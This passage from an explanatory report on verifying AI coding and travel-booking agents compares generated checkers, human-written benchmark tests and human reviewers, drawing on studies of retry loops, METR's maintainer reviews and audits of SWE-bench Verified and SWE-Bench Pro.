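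Rerunning an inconsistent checker carries the same risk as retrying the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a system that reruns a flaky check until it passes, without recording the earlier runs, will collect outputs that passed by luck. Rerunning is reasonable after a timeout or a lost connection, provided the output and the checker stay the same and every run is recorded. A fail verdict from a completed run should stand unless someone finds a fault in the checker.

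Retries can also do damage when the agent changes records. If a tool reports an error after making a booking, an agent that tries again may make a second one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compared agents that retried at once with agents that first looked up whether the action had gone through. Looking first sharply reduced duplicate actions, and agents that looked but never retried did about as well as those that did both. In the travel example, the agent should read the current state of both March bookings before it responds to a failed check.

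### What retrying gained in two experiments

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriMAP, a system that uses generated checks to decide when to try again. GPT-4.1 splits a task into subtasks and writes checks for each one, some in Python and some as questions for a model judge. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, does the subtasks. If any check fails, GPT-4o-mini gets the error message or the judge's explanation and tries again, for up to three attempts in all. If the subtask still fails, GPT-4.1 writes a new plan and the work restarts, with a limit of five rounds.

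The table compares the full system with a version that ran through one plan and carried on whatever the checks found. The last column is GPT-4.1 working alone with the same tools:

| Benchmark | Tasks | VeriMAP without retries | Full VeriMAP | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 74 | 31.1% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| Olympiads (mathematics) | 500 | 32.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |
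| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 500 | 89.2% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 91.2% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 500 | 75.4% | 78.2% | 68.4% |

Retries and new plans helped VeriMAP on all five benchmarks, and helped most on the two hardest. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the 9.5-point gain amounts to only seven tasks. On Olympiads, the gain was 46 problems, but even with it VeriMAP was barely better than GPT-4.1 alone. With o3, a stronger reasoning model, as the planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiads problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone.

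Retries helped less with a generic judge that was given only the subtask's instructions. They raised the system's score by 5.4 points on Olympiads and not at all on BigCodeBench-Hard, where the judge passed every program that turned out to be wrong. A retry therefore had little chance to help there. The specific checks caught more errors, so they led to more attempts.

Even so, VeriMAP's final verdicts were poor evidence of whether an answer was right. Xu and colleagues report false passes and false rejections as percentages, which fit their other results only if they are shares of all tasks. On that reading, 17 of the 74 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks ended in a false pass and 16 in a false rejection. Of the 31 programs that passed, 14 were right (45%), and of the 43 that failed, 16 were right (37%). On Olympiads, a pass only raised the chance that an answer was right from 41% to 42%. On GSM8K,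 every wrong final answer had passed. Part of the reason is that the system keeps trying until something passes, so most of the remaining wrong answers are ones its checks can't detect. A developer can therefore gain several points of accuracy from such a loop but still have little reason to trust its final "pass".

Su and colleagues tested how much the content of the feedback matters. They took nine writing instructions, with between two and ten constraints each, that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. In one condition, NSVIF told GPT-4.1 which constraint the text violated and how. In the other, GPT-4.1 learned only that the text had failed:

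| Feedback | Passed in fewer than three rounds | Took longer | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint and explanation | 5 | 4 (all in fewer than five rounds) | 0 |
| Only "fail" | 5 | 1 (11 rounds) | 3 (limit of 15 rounds) |

Specific feedback helped with the harder instructions, particularly those about word count and tone. When a first draft was far from the required word count, GPT-4.1 brought it closer over several rounds by editing sentences. But nine instructions are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and a text counted as successful if NSVIF passed it. In the main test, NSVIF passed about 5% of the wrong texts. At that rate, a writer who never satisfied the instruction would still get a pass within four independent rounds about 20% of the time. A separate check of the final texts would have shown whether they had improved.

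### The report to the user

The travel user needs more than an overall verdict, because a fail may be the checker's fault and a pass covers only what the checker tested. Suppose the agent has cancelled the bookings and saved the file. A useful report could look like this:

> This result needs attention. Three checks passed, one failed, one is undecided and one did not run. In the checks, "March bookings" means trips that take place in March, and "date" means the date of the refund. This was the agent's first attempt.

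| Criterion | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both March bookings are cancelled | Pass | The booking system shows both as "cancelled" |
| No other booking has changed | Unchecked | There is no copy of the account from before the run. The April booking is now "confirmed" for 9 April |
| The refunds match the booking system | Undecided | The refund service timed out twice. The file lists $212.00 and $148.50 |
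| The file opens as a spreadsheet | Pass | `refunds.xlsx` opened and has one sheet |
| The refund rows are in date order | Pass | The rows have the dates 12 March and 18 March |
| The last row holds the correct total | Fail | The last row shows $350.50, but the two refunds add up to $360.50 |

The evidence for the failure lets the user add two numbers and see at once that the checker is right. That matters when a large share of failures may be false. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a short guide for developers, similarly recommends that the agent supply evidence such as test output or a screenshot, because reading it is quicker than running the check again.

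The report should not turn the results into a score such as "three out of six", because the check that could not run might have caught the most serious mistake. The user can do that check by looking at the April booking, so the report gives the booking's current date.

The results also determine what happens next. The agent should correct the total and leave the cancellations alone. The program should query the refund service again, then rerun all the checks on the new file. If the refunds are wrong, the agent will have to correct the total again.

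The developer needs a fuller record than the report provides. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing, for every verdict, the exact versions of the output and the checker, the environment, the time and the raw result. Each rerun gets a new entry, so the record shows how many runs it took to get a pass.

A percentage such as "98% likely to be right" belongs in the report only if the developer has measured the agent's success rate and the checker's two rates on similar tasks. Nobody has those numbers for a checker that a model just wrote for one request. The report can instead give the results of tests of the checker, for example that it passed one correct output and three permitted variants and failed six broken ones. If nobody has seen the checker pass a correct output, the report should mention that next to any fail.

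## How generated checks compare with human reviewers and human-written tests

A developer who doubts a generated checker can use human-written tests or ask a person to review the agent's output. Researchers grade generated checkers against both. Human-written tests and reviewers' judgments are also sometimes wrong, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

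In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of code changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. An agent counts as solving an issue if its change passes the tests from the original repair. METR asked four active maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

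The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only about 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect how the changes were reviewed more than their quality. Opinions differ, standards change, and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks.

METR adjusts for this by dividing every merge rate by 0.68. Suppose an agent's changes pass the tests on 60% of issues and the maintainers would merge 25% (invented numbers). The adjustment raises the merge rate to 25/0.68, or 37%, which narrows the gap from 35 points to 23. In METR's actual data, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

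The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good change from a model as a good change from a person. It is also based on only 47 human changes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were never meant to check code quality, so the rejection rate of roughly half is not their false-pass rate. A user who only needs a working program may not care about code quality. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet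 had more functional failures than its predecessor, and GPT-5 had weaker code quality than the Claude models.

When METR counted every change that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the gap was still 23.8 points before adjustment, so fussiness about the last details does not explain all of it.

Each agent had only one attempt, while human contributors usually get feedback and revise their work, so METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. Current models may also do better, since the newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

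The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found a valid change for only one issue, so METR assumed in its main analysis that the tests reject no valid work. Later audits make that assumption doubtful.

### Faults in human-written tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by asking three experts to review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. Two years later, it audited 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair with a different function name fails. OpenAI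 chose hard problems, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the roughly 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the 500, and all had passed the first review.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after an audit that put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* names four kinds of fault:

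| Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The tests enforce details that the request leaves open | Correct work fails |
| The request omits a requirement that the tests enforce | Correct work fails |
| The tests cover too little of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |
| The request is misleading or contradicts the tests | An agent that follows the request fails |

The audit compared model-assisted review with human review. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment on each task. This model-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before they could read the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

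The two reviews differed most on tests that covered too little. Engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the agent-assisted review. The agents therefore found many of the same faults as people but were worse at noticing what a test left out, a weakness models also have when they write criteria. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so the audit cannot show how many faults both would have missed.

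An earlier audit of 100 random tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, used Claude and also reported many lenient tests. It describes one task whose tests require a wrong answer. The operator "is not one of" should return true for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, because 3 is not in the list, but the test passes only if it returns false. The project's developers had implemented the operator incorrectly and later fixed it, but the benchmark kept the original tests.

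Scale AI has since repaired the benchmark, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare figure for how long human review takes. In the last round of audits, agents flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags and validating repairs, or about two hours per flagged task. The engineers rejected the flag for 45 of the tasks, so a developer who had acted on every flag would have changed many sound tasks. Altogether, the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 247 of these, the main fault was in the grading program or its environment.

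A cheaper method gets a similar result for overly strict tests. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two models only the request and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable solution would pass. A task was flagged if both models answered no. On 206 tasks where the right answer was known, the pair flagged 89% of those whose tests human audits had found too strict and 4% of those whose tests were known to be fine. Claude Opus 5.5 alone had the same rates, while GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the fine tasks.

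On the full benchmarks, the two judges flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 changes that had failed them, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more changes pass, but when the model had to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, only 29% of the failed changes passed. Many of the original failures were therefore probably false rejections. If so, METR's gap is somewhat too large, because maintainers would have merged some of the changes that the tests rejected.

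Human-written tests can also be too weak. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original repair modified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests and found that 7.8% of the changes that had passed were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds model-generated tests to the developers' own. Aggarwal and Hu report that these stronger tests reject about 20% of the previously passing changes by the top 30 agents. Generated tests can catch mistakes that human-written tests miss, although some of these rejections may also be false.

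### Comparisons on the same outputs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared generated checkers, human-written checks and human reviewers on the same outputs and reported the time and cost of each. A few studies make part of that comparison.

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents. They then compared the experts' verdicts with those of model judges and of the rules that people had written for each benchmark:

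| Method | Successful runs accepted | Share of passes that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written rules | 55.9% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 83.1% | 69.8% |

The human-written rules rejected 44% of the successful runs, so people also write checks that are too strict. The GPT-4o judge was more lenient than the rules, just as judges were more lenient than generated code in the other comparisons. GPT-4o is now old, and a newer judge might improve on both of its figures.

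Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured what a separate model adds to human-written tests. They collected 90 agent-written changes to Django that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Using the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* and a review of every label, they classified 55 changes as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewing model read the issue and the change, and could write and run tests of its own. At the high effort setting, three models gave these results:

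| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Mean cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45% | 6% | $0.12 | 49 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 9% | $0.05 | 30 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 11% | $0.01 | 59 seconds |

If about 17% of the changes that pass the tests are wrong, a review by Opus raises the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%. That is a useful gain for 12 cents, but Opus still accepts nearly half of the wrong changes.

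Even this result is uncertain, because some of the labels may be wrong. For 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, a model judged that the issue may not require what the failing test checks. Some of the reviewer's apparent mistakes may therefore be correct verdicts. The developers' tests could not resolve this, because every change had already passed them.

A review that costs little can still be expensive relative to the work it checks. *Sherlock* (2025) found that having a model check a single output could multiply a run's cost by up to 53 and its duration by up to 29. These are the maximums across several methods and kinds of task, and prices have fallen since.

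*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the best comparison of development time. A human expert spent three weeks and 32 experiments building a model judge for web tasks. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own prompts for the same code framework in about a day. The expert's version reached a kappa of about 0.7 with human verdicts, and the agent's reached about 0.55. The agent tended to adjust thresholds and wording to fix individual failures, while the expert introduced general rules, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones. When the agent started from the expert's finished version, it improved that version. Weeks of work could be worthwhile for this judge because it covers many tasks, but not for a checker that a developer uses once.

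### How often reviewers disagree

Two people who watch an agent's run usually agree on whether it succeeded. Annotators agreed on 89.3% of the *AgentRewardBench* runs that were annotated twice. The agreement rate for phone agents was 88.4% in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026). Software engineers who labeled 150 records for *Change2Task* (2026) agreed on 84.0%, slightly less often than two model judges did (86.7%).

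People agree less on open-ended work. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed on about 71% of the pairs. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) had three experts sort 60 code-review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and each two experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments.

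Agreement gives a rough estimate of how accurate a single reviewer is. Suppose that each output is either right or wrong, and that two reviewers each judge it correctly with probability *q*, independently. They agree when both are correct or both are mistaken:

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

If reviewers make mistakes independently, an agreement of 88.4% implies that each is correct about 94% of the time. If they share some mistakes, the true figure is lower. Even a perfect checker would match such a reviewer on only about 94% of outputs. The coded checks that Wei and colleagues tested matched human verdicts equally often, so some of the mismatches could be human errors.

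Rosset and colleagues had two annotators judge each of 106 web-agent runs, and the annotators disagreed about the outcome in 22. After reading the model judge's verdict and reasons, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, but still disagreed on 18 runs. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, after the judge's reasons identified something the annotators had missed. One annotator reported becoming "more cautious about rewarding plausibility over verified completion". Some annotators may have deferred to the judge, so the 16.6% is not a reliable measure of human error.

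Reviewers are more likely to make such mistakes on long runs. *AgentLens* (2026) describes grading long coding runs by hand as exhausting and error-prone, because the reviewer must read a lengthy record of each run and apply several pages of criteria. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged code changes and reports that 62% of approvals had no comment. In changes of more than 1,000 lines, each line got about a quarter of the attention that lines in mid-sized changes did. These figures are only weak evidence of careless review, because Reviewsaur sells a review tool and a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

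### Four arrangements

A person can enter the procedure at three points, or a developer can leave the checking to a separate model:

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads the output | Work that solves the wrong problem, and poor quality that nobody thought to prohibit | Effects that the output does not show, and details in long runs | Time for every output |
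| A person reads the criteria | Misread or invented requirements | Omissions, and mistakes in the code | Usually minutes, once per request |
| A person reads the checker code | Conditions that the request does not justify | Requirements that no line of code tests | A programmer's time for every checker |
| A separate model checks | Faults that it can find by reading or running the work | Misreadings that it shares with the agent, and many subtle faults | Cents and about a minute for each code review in the Django test |

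*Reading the output* is the only method in which the person who knows the purpose of the request sees the result. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) argues for it from his experience maintaining Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine. He still sees much AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or treats a symptom without fixing the cause. Reading is less reliable for catching side effects. The travel user who opens the spreadsheet can see a wrong total immediately, but won't learn about a cancelled April booking without also opening the account.

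Lamb's experience also shows why reading every change becomes impractical. DataFusion had about 300 open code changes in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and one account submitted 12 in under three hours. Creating a change now takes far less effort than reviewing it. AI reviewers may not reduce maintainers' workload. Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Reviews of human-written changes became faster, but the projects also received more changes, those from bots took longer to review, and the total burden on maintainers rose.

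Reading the criteria takes little time, and a reviewer only has to do it once for any number of outputs. However, a reviewer who accepts bad criteria will judge the outputs badly. In *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues had people choose the better of two responses. They were right 92% of the time with human-written criteria, but only 61% with model-written criteria. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared several generators with financial experts and found that generated criteria also tend to name a topic without the value needed to check it. For example, "The report states the company's revenue" would accept any number. Reviewers should therefore look for values as well as topics, and can write down the two or three most important requirements before reading the model's list.

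A list of criteria written by one person is also incomplete. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders who wrote criteria for the same business cases listed 10.7 items on average, and two graders' lists differed in length by an average of 3.6 items.

Reading the checker code works well for spotting a visibly unjustified condition. For example, anyone can see that the description does not contain the name in the `get_annotation` import. Reading works less well for omissions, and the screening of SWE-bench Verified showed that even three experts can pass a bad test. A concrete example is better evidence than another opinion. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit in which models had to write a reasonable alternative fix and show that a test rejected it before they could declare the test too strict. Dan and colleagues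 took a similar precaution with people. They gave a task's repaired instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the repair only if that engineer's work passed the hidden tests. A developer can test a generated checker in the same way, by asking someone who has not read it to do the task.

Using a separate model is the only arrangement that needs no human time for the check itself, and a second agent that handles the tests doesn't see the first agent's reasoning. People still have to deal with its findings, and reading a suggestion takes time even if nobody adopts it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower share than for suggestions from human reviewers.

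### Dividing the work

Most teams that run agents still rely on people to check outputs. In a survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% used human review, 52% used model judges and 42% used rule-based checks. Every interviewed team that used model judges combined them with human review. Some had experts review the judge's low-confidence verdicts and a random sample of the rest.

The same division works for generated checkers. In the calculation with GPT-6-astra's rates, the checker rejected 450 of 1,000 outputs, including 189 of the 200 wrong ones. At five minutes per output, a person would need 38 hours to read only the rejected outputs, compared with 83 hours to read all 1,000.

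Reviewing a random 5% of the passes adds 28 outputs, or a little over two hours. Only 11 of the 550 passes are wrong, so a sample of this size has about a 57% chance of containing no wrong outputs. If a fault in the checker raised the share of wrong passes to 20%, that chance would fall to about 0.2%. The sample is too small to measure a low error rate, but it would almost certainly reveal a fault that serious.

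Random sampling is unsuitable for actions that nobody can undo. Before the agent cancels a non-refundable booking, the user should confirm which booking it is, because a reviewer who finds a mistake afterwards cannot get the money back.
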